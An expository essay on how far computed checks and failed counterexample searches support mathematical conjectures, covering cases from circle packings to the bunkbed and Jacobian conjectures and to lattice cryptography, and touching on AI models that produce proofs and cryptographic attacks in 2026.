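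The computed zeros had therefore supported the correct conclusion. Nine months before the proof, *The Riemann Hypothesis* had called them "overwhelming evidence", which is harder to justify. In the cautious model described earlier, where false conjectures often fail very late, twelve trillion successes would raise a probability of 50% only to about 93%. Computed values also agreed with a similar conjecture that is false. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for any exponent above 1/2, the size of the Mertens function M(x) eventually stays below x raised to that exponent. Mertens conjectured a stricter limit of √x, and every table of M(x) was consistent with both. People who believed the Riemann hypothesis and doubted Mertens's conjecture were right about both, but they needed theory to distinguish them.

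### Circles that should have appeared

Draw four circles that all touch one another, with one of them enclosing the other three. Then fill each gap with a circle that touches its three neighbours, and continue forever. The result is an Apollonian circle packing. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for the enclosing circle. If four touching circles have curvatures a, b, c and d, the other circle that touches the last three has curvature

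2(b + c + d) − a.

A packing that starts with circles of curvature −1, 2, 2 and 3 therefore contains only whole-number curvatures, such as 2(2 + 2 + 3) + 1 = 15.

If the four starting curvatures have no common factor, the curvatures in a packing can have only six or eight of the 24 possible remainders on division by 24, depending on the packing. The local-global conjecture was that every large enough whole number with one of these remainders is the curvature of some circle in the packing.

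Fuchs and Sanden (2010), in *Some experiments with integral Apollonian circle packings*, tested two packings by computer. They found no exceptions above a million in the Bugeye packing, which starts with −1, 2, 2 and 3. In the Coins packing, which starts with −11, 21, 24 and 28, they still found exceptions above 100 million, but concluded that these probably also stop at some larger number.

The number of circles with curvature below x grows like x to the power 1.306, so the average number of circles for each whole number near x increases with x. Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich later proved that the share of allowed numbers that are missing tends to zero. Like Goldbach's conjecture, this one was thus supported by a successful computer search, a rising number of chances for each case to succeed, and a theorem covering almost all cases.

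Haag, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) disproved the conjecture for infinitely many packings in *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false*. While working on another problem, they noticed that curvatures of the form 24m² never occur in the same packing as curvatures of the form 8n² with n not divisible by 3, although the remainders alone would allow both in some packings. This led them to families of missing numbers.

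Their simplest example is the packing that starts with −3, 5, 8 and 8, which contains no square curvature. The proof tests pairs of touching circles whose curvatures have no common factor. Roughly, a pair passes if one curvature leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by the other. Quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about such remainders, implies that either every such pair in the packing passes or none does. The pair 8 and 5 fails, because 8 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and squares leave only 0, 1 or 4. A circle with a square curvature would be part of a pair that passes, so the packing can't contain one.

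The squares of multiples of 6 have allowed remainders but never appear in this packing, so 36, 144, 324 and infinitely many other allowed numbers are missing. They are easy to overlook because up to 100 million they make up only 1,666 of the 25 million allowed numbers, and their share keeps falling. This is consistent with Bourgain and Kontorovich's theorem, which limits how common exceptions are but allows infinitely many.

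The conjecture is still open for the Bugeye packing, where the data looked best. It is false for the Coins packing, where the data had shown exceptions above 100 million. Fuchs and Sanden's numbers were correct and gave reason to doubt the conjecture, but people expected a finite list of exceptions and took the missing numbers for its last members. They had to notice which numbers were missing to correct this impression, because a count would not have been enough.

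Random models treat the ways a number could occur as nearly independent, but here a single algebraic fact rules out all of them for certain squares. Haag and colleagues now conjecture that, apart from the families they identified, only finitely many numbers are missing. Their computations, with limits between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², appear to support this. *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) extends the disproof to a wider class of packings.

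### The bunkbed conjecture

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. A bunkbed consists of two copies of a graph, one above the other, with vertical posts connecting some vertices to their copies. Each edge within the two copies is then deleted independently with probability 1/2, while all the posts remain. In the 1980s Pieter Kasteleyn conjectured that a vertex u on the lower bunk is always at least as likely to remain connected to another lower vertex v as to the copy of v on the upper bunk.

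Suppose a triangle has vertices u, v and w, with a single post at w, and each edge is kept with probability 1/2. Then u is connected to v, either directly or through w, with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, or about 0.63. For u to reach the copy of v, u must be connected to w on the lower bunk, and the copy of w must be connected to the copy of v on the upper bunk. Each connection has probability 5/8, so the probability of both is 25/64, or about 0.39.

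The conjecture was true for every small graph people tried, and mathematicians proved it for some special families, including graphs in which an edge joins every pair of vertices. But its appeal was mostly intuitive, because a path to the upper bunk has to use a post, which seems only to make the path harder to complete.

In 2024 Lawrence Hollom found a counterexample to a generalised version of the bunkbed conjecture in which one edge can join three vertices. Later that year Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin replaced each of his three-vertex edges with a large ordinary graph that behaves in nearly the same way. The resulting graph has 7,222 vertices. In its bunkbed, the connection to the upper bunk is more likely than the connection to the lower bunk, by less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰.

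Small graphs misled people about the bunkbed conjecture, although they were a poor sample. There are about 12 million connected graphs with ten vertices and a billion with eleven, so an exhaustive search cannot get much further. Testing larger graphs by deleting edges at random would not have exposed this counterexample either, because a difference of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ trials to detect. Unlike Goldbach's conjecture, the bunkbed conjecture had no calculation suggesting that larger cases were less likely to fail.

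### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs at the right scale. In a grid with spacing 1, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight that are 3 units one way and 4 the other. If we shrink a large grid so that this distance becomes 1, about 6n pairs are one unit apart. In larger grids, other distances give each point even more neighbours, but the number of pairs per point still grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

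Very little of the belief in this conjecture came from computed values, because finding the exact maximum is hard even for a few dozen points. The known values don't support it either. The maximum is 18 pairs for 9 points, 27 for 12 and 33 for 14, close to the values of n to the power 4/3, which are 18.7, 27.5 and 33.7. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that the maximum grows no faster than a constant times this power, which itself grows much faster than Erdős expected the maximum to grow. Someone who extended the table might have guessed that the maximum really does grow as fast as this power.

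Supporters of the conjecture relied mainly on the fact that nobody had found an arrangement of points much better than the grids in eighty years. An internal OpenAI model found one in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. People had generalised from their own failed attempts, which is a different kind of induction from inferring a universal claim from its checked cases. The arrangements they knew how to construct were a small and probably unrepresentative sample of all possible arrangements.

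### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only polynomials. Its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the slopes of the polynomials, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse, the map that undoes it, sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, is that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

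The strongest results in favour of the Jacobian conjecture were theorems about maps of limited degree. Stuart Wang proved it in 1980 for polynomial maps of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and Tzuong-Tsieng Moh proved it in 1983 for two variables up to degree 100. But Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright had shown in 1982 that the whole conjecture would follow from the case of degree 3 in all dimensions, which is one degree higher than Wang's result.

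By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is therefore also false in every higher dimension, because we can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. Confirming a counterexample only requires multiplying out the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output.

Finding a counterexample is much harder. Three polynomials of degree 5 in three variables have a total of 168 coefficients, so even if every coefficient must be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible maps. Nobody had searched more than a tiny fraction of all three-variable maps. The counterexample does not affect the two-variable case that Moh studied, but anyone whose confidence about three variables came from his result had wrongly assumed that the two cases were alike.

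### What can be counted?

Of these five conjectures, one turned out to be true and four false, but these counts don't measure how often computed evidence misleads. The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures had little such evidence, and people remember all five because they were famous or because the outcome was surprising. Conjectures that fail after a few cases usually never reach print, and those with easy proofs become minor theorems.

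Nobody can give a base rate for how often conjectures with strong computed support turn out to be true, because no suitable list of conjectures appears to exist. The conjectures would have to be chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, and the list would have to record how far people had checked each one and whether it was later proved or disproved.

Even a complete record of settled conjectures could be badly misleading, because proofs and counterexamples are not equally easy to find. Suppose 90 of 100 conjectures are true. If mathematicians prove 9 of the true ones and refute 5 of the false ones, 36% of the settled conjectures (5 of 14) are false, compared with 10% of all 100. The record can also understate the share of false conjectures. If most of the false ones fail only far beyond the reach of computers, they may stay open for centuries while proofs of the true ones accumulate. With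 45 proofs and one refutation, only 2% of the settled conjectures would be false.

Adamczewski's collection of open OEIS conjectures comes closest to what is needed, since it at least has a definite total. But it leaves out conjectures that people had settled before he compiled it. The limited budget for each attempt also favoured short proofs and counterexamples that a computer could find, so the share of false conjectures could be very different among those the language model failed to settle.

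Whoever compiled the list would also have to decide what counts as one conjecture. Mathematicians had derived many results by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof made them all theorems at once. If each were listed separately, that one proof would add dozens of successes. The list would also have to separate conjectures supported only by checked cases from those also supported by a random model or a partial proof. The conjecture about circle packings had all three kinds of support and was still false, but one example cannot show how reliable each kind usually is.

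## What is gained and what is risked by relying on an unproved pattern?

Mathematicians and programmers constantly rely on well-supported conjectures, although nobody knows how often such conjectures turn out to be false. How much support they should ask for depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

### Working without a proof

A wrong pattern does little harm if mathematicians use it only to decide what to prove. In the early 1790s, Gauss guessed the prime number theorem from tables of primes. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved it in 1896. If Gauss had been wrong, mathematicians would have wasted some time but would not have accepted anything false.

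A conditional theorem states that a conclusion is true if some unproved hypothesis is true. In 1997 Deshouillers, te Riele, Gove Effinger and Dmitrii Zinoviev proved that the generalised Riemann hypothesis implies the three-prime version of Goldbach's conjecture. Until Helfgott proved the three-prime version without the hypothesis in 2013, the conditional theorem offered a way to test the hypothesis, because a single odd number above 5 that was not the sum of three primes would have refuted the hypothesis.

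Conditional theorems can also justify algorithms. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for primes that is always correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. For a 1,024-bit number (about 308 digits), the test needs about a million trials. Since the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, the test no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

Programs that create encryption keys need primes of about this size, and a million trials for each would take too long. There are faster ways to prove that a number is prime, but most programs accept a probable prime. They use Michael Rabin's version of the test, which runs a few dozen trials with randomly chosen values. A composite number passes each trial with a probability of at most 1/4.

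The probability that a number is composite after it has passed depends on how rare primes are as well as on this limit. Only about one in 355 random odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so the odds before testing are 354 to 1 against the number being prime. Ten successful trials multiply the odds of it being prime by at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, to roughly 3,000 to 1 in favour. After forty trials the odds are more than 10²¹ to 1, and an error is more likely to come from a computer fault than from chance. The Baillie–PSW test has no such guarantee. People who use it rely on the fact that no composite is known to have passed it, even though a random model predicts that some will.

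### When the assumption is false

Many results depend on the exponential time hypothesis and would lose their support if it turned out to be false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above 0. A stronger version of the hypothesis is a similar claim about longer conditions.

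In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that the strong hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists some of the results that depended on it. One is about the problem of deciding whether any two of n strings of 0s and 1s never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and the strong hypothesis implied that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. The theorem "if the strong hypothesis is true, no such algorithm exists" is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion, though Fortnow points out that the conclusion may still be true.

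The new algorithm replaces n in the exponent with roughly n × log log n/√(log n), where the logarithms are to base 2. The factor multiplying n tends to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but so slowly that it is still 1/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶, even before allowing for a constant that the formula leaves out. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. Anyone who had used the hypothesis to predict how long a real computer would take was therefore no worse off, but people who had used it to prove theorems about all sizes of input had to start again.

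A false conjecture can also waste the time of people who try to prove it. Mathematicians had tried for almost forty years to prove the bunkbed conjecture, and Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024) noted in *The bunkbed conjecture is false* that repeated attempts had failed. Not all of this work was wasted, because the proofs for special families of graphs are still correct.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a mathematician is 95% confident in each of an argument's twenty steps, and the argument fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the probability that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, she would need to be about 99.7% confident in each step.

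Dependence between the steps can change this result. If all twenty follow from a single hypothesis in which she has 95% credence, and all are wrong if it is false, she can be 95% confident in the whole argument. If instead she knows that exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, her credence in each step is still 95%, but the argument is certain to fail.

Real arguments usually fall in between. Suppose she has 96% credence in a hypothesis that all twenty steps need, and each step has a further independent 1% chance of being wrong even if the hypothesis is true. Her credence in each step is again about 95%, but her credence in the whole argument is 0.96 × 0.99²⁰, or about 79%, because the risk that the hypothesis is false counts only once.

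When several arguments support the same conclusion, shared assumptions can make it more likely that all of them are wrong. If three independent arguments each have a one in five chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 125. If they share the same weak point, that chance may be as high as one in five.

### Key sizes and failed attacks

The stakes are highest in cryptography, where people choose key sizes by extrapolation. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only if nobody can factor the large numbers it uses. In 2020 six researchers factored an 829-bit number on many machines, a calculation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Nobody can time the same calculation for the 2,048-bit numbers in common use, but by the usual formula it would take more than 200 billion times as much work.

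This extrapolation could fail in two ways. The formula comes from a heuristic argument, which assumes that certain numbers in the calculation have small factors as often as random numbers of the same size. The formula also describes only the standard method, and nobody has proved that no faster one exists. People believe that factoring is hard partly because many have failed to find a fast method, but failed attempts also supported Erdős's false conjecture about unit distances.

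A large enough quantum computer could factor these numbers quickly, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum systems, which are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Many of these systems depend on hard lattice problems. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) noted that decades of attempts to break lattice systems with ordinary computers had failed, but researchers had done much less work on quantum attacks. The failed attempts were therefore much better evidence of security against ordinary attacks than against quantum ones.

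Heuristic estimates can also make a system look weaker than it is. In 2021 and 2022 two groups estimated that improved attacks would bring several lattice systems below their intended level of security. Their estimates treated a very large number of related quantities as independent. In 2023 Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed that this assumption contradicted proved theorems in some settings and well-tested predictions in others. Their small experiments also showed failures that the estimates had not predicted. They concluded that the estimates had probably greatly overstated the attacks' chances of success.

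In November 2026, a different assumption came into question, this one about ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on a system called Kyber. Kyber's lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes the system more efficient. The designers, quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), set this structure aside in their security analysis because the best known attacks did not use it.

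On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does use it. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company produced the research with unreleased Claude models and shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. Anthropic said the results made it somewhat less confident, over the long run, in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and a related standard, ML-DSA.

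The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of 21 cryptographers, assessed the findings the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Even for the smallest versions of the standards, it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The algorithm matters because, if designers made each structured component of the system larger, the system's security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than people had believed. But the standards reach higher security levels by adding more components of a fixed size, so the result does not lead directly to a prediction about them.

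Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster and called for an urgent re-evaluation of earlier projections because of progress in AI. The new standards also depend on an unproved assumption, but moving faster is still reasonable because a much smaller quantum computer would break the systems they replace.

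CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each system independently had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. If both depended on the same mistaken belief about lattices, that chance could be as high as 5%, in which case the second system would add no protection.

### Theorems with a price

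Mathematicians could be open about such risks by publishing unproved results with a probability attached. Zeilberger (1993) predicted in *Theorems for a Price* that they would. He imagined an abstract from about 2100 in which Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999 and complete certainty would cost $10 billion.

Zeilberger's main example was a large class of identities between sums. For these, a theorem reduces the proof to showing that a system of linear equations has a solution. The equations are slow to solve because they contain symbols such as n, but replacing the symbols with particular numbers makes them much easier. A random system with more equations than unknowns is unlikely to have a solution, so if the system can be solved for several choices of numbers, the identity is almost certainly true. He thought paying for full certainty was usually a waste of money.

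In his scheme, if a statement with price p and another with price q together imply a third, the third has price p + q. This is a safe upper limit, although it counts twice any unproved identity that both statements need. Similarly, the chance that at least one statement is false is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being false, whether or not they are independent. For twenty results that each have a 99.999% chance of being true, that sum is one in 5,000. For twenty results at 95%, it is 100%, so the limit is useless. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* describes this growth of error as a practical problem with publishing probabilities.

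Goldbach's conjecture fits the scheme less well than the identities do. Zeilberger could estimate the cost of settling an identity because he knew a procedure that would do it. Nobody knows a procedure that is certain to settle Goldbach's conjecture, so nobody could justify an estimate of $10 billion. The figure of 0.99999 has a similar problem, since it would depend on the author's prior. Where a theorem limits the chance that a false statement would have passed the test, it would be better to publish that limit and let readers supply their own priors.

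Journals have mostly refused to accept such evidence. Zeilberger complains in *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017) that two journals rejected his and Drew Sills's disproof of a conjecture by Hans Rademacher because it was not rigorous enough. One called it "too computational". Another of his papers, which gave a plan for a proof and evidence that it would work, was called "too experimental". A year later he and his co-authors found a way to carry out the plan, and a leading journal accepted the result. George Andrews, the friend who had objected to the Rademacher paper, had already replied to the original proposal in 1994, in a paper whose title ends "you've got to be kidding!" and which Zeilberger cites in *Curing the Andrews syndrom*.

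The bunkbed conjecture is a good test of the dispute because simulation can in principle make a counterexample almost certain without proving it. Gladkov and colleagues ran computer experiments, but their disproof does not depend on them. They also found a much smaller counterexample, with 82 vertices, but even there the two probabilities differ by only about 10⁻⁴⁷, far too little for simulation to detect.

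Even where the difference was large enough to detect, a confidence level of 99.99% could mislead. If researchers tested 10,000 graphs in which the two probabilities were exactly equal, they should expect about one to look like a counterexample at that level by chance. Readers would need to know how many graphs the researchers had tested, and a fresh simulation of the suspicious graph would be more convincing than the original.

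### Reasons to want a proof

Readers can check a proof by reading it, but to accept a random test, they must trust that the author chose the numbers fairly and did not leave out failed attempts. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls this property of proofs transferability, and thinks it explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic arguments even when the chance of error is tiny.

A proof also shows which assumptions it uses, so people can tell whether the result applies in a new setting. The collections of knots didn't show where the false conjecture about them would fail, but the proof of the corrected version showed which quantity mattered. In primality testing, for example, researchers in 2018 constructed composite numbers that several widely used programs accepted as prime. The tests were reliable for numbers chosen at random, but not for numbers chosen to fool them.

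Proofs also protect against shared mistakes. Paseau notes that mathematicians take each other's judgements into account when they decide how strong the evidence for a conjecture is. A hundred experts who agree may therefore have far fewer than a hundred independent reasons. A proof can be checked regardless of how many experts already believed the conclusion.

Most people who accept a theorem have not checked its proof. As Paseau says, they rely on reports from others, and those reports can be wrong. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993, contained a flaw that he and Richard Taylor later repaired. The difference between proof and other evidence is therefore partly one of degree, at least for the reader. But experts can find a flaw in a proof by examining its steps, while examining a list of successful cases cannot show whether a later one will fail.

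### When proof becomes cheap

Zeilberger's proposal depends on the price of certainty, which he expected to keep rising. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015) predicted that within fifty years mathematicians would no longer need fully rigorous proofs in most of their subject. Instead, many proofs have become cheaper. For example, a language model settled OEIS conjectures for at most $50 per attempt. In 1993 Zeilberger thought people would quite likely consider the Riemann hypothesis trivial in two hundred years, and it had a computer-checked proof after 33.

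When a proof costs $50, there is little reason to publish a probability instead. Proving every step of a long argument separately also becomes practical. The remaining doubt is mostly shared between the steps, since a fault in the proof checker could affect all of them. Using several independent checkers reduces that doubt. Machine checking can also help stop false alarms. In August 2026 a preprint claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, by fprox, links to a refutation posted with Lean code.

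A proof produced with little effort may not explain much. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that in November 2026 Tao criticised current AI proofs for their lack of understanding. But people can work towards an explanation once they know that a statement is true. About a month after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page refutation. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore ideas, but that the main ideas were their own.

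Cryptographers have less to gain from proofs becoming easier to produce, because proving that no efficient algorithm can solve their lattice problems would require proving that P is not equal to NP, one of the central problems in computer science. Searching for attacks has also become cheaper. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an Anthropic model took about 60 hours and $100,000 to develop and verify a faster, though still impractical, attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. The person guiding the model was not a lattice specialist.

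Decades of failed attempts by human experts are now less reassuring, because they may be weak evidence of what a machine would find. Failed attempts by machines could replace them as evidence, but only if people hear about them. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.
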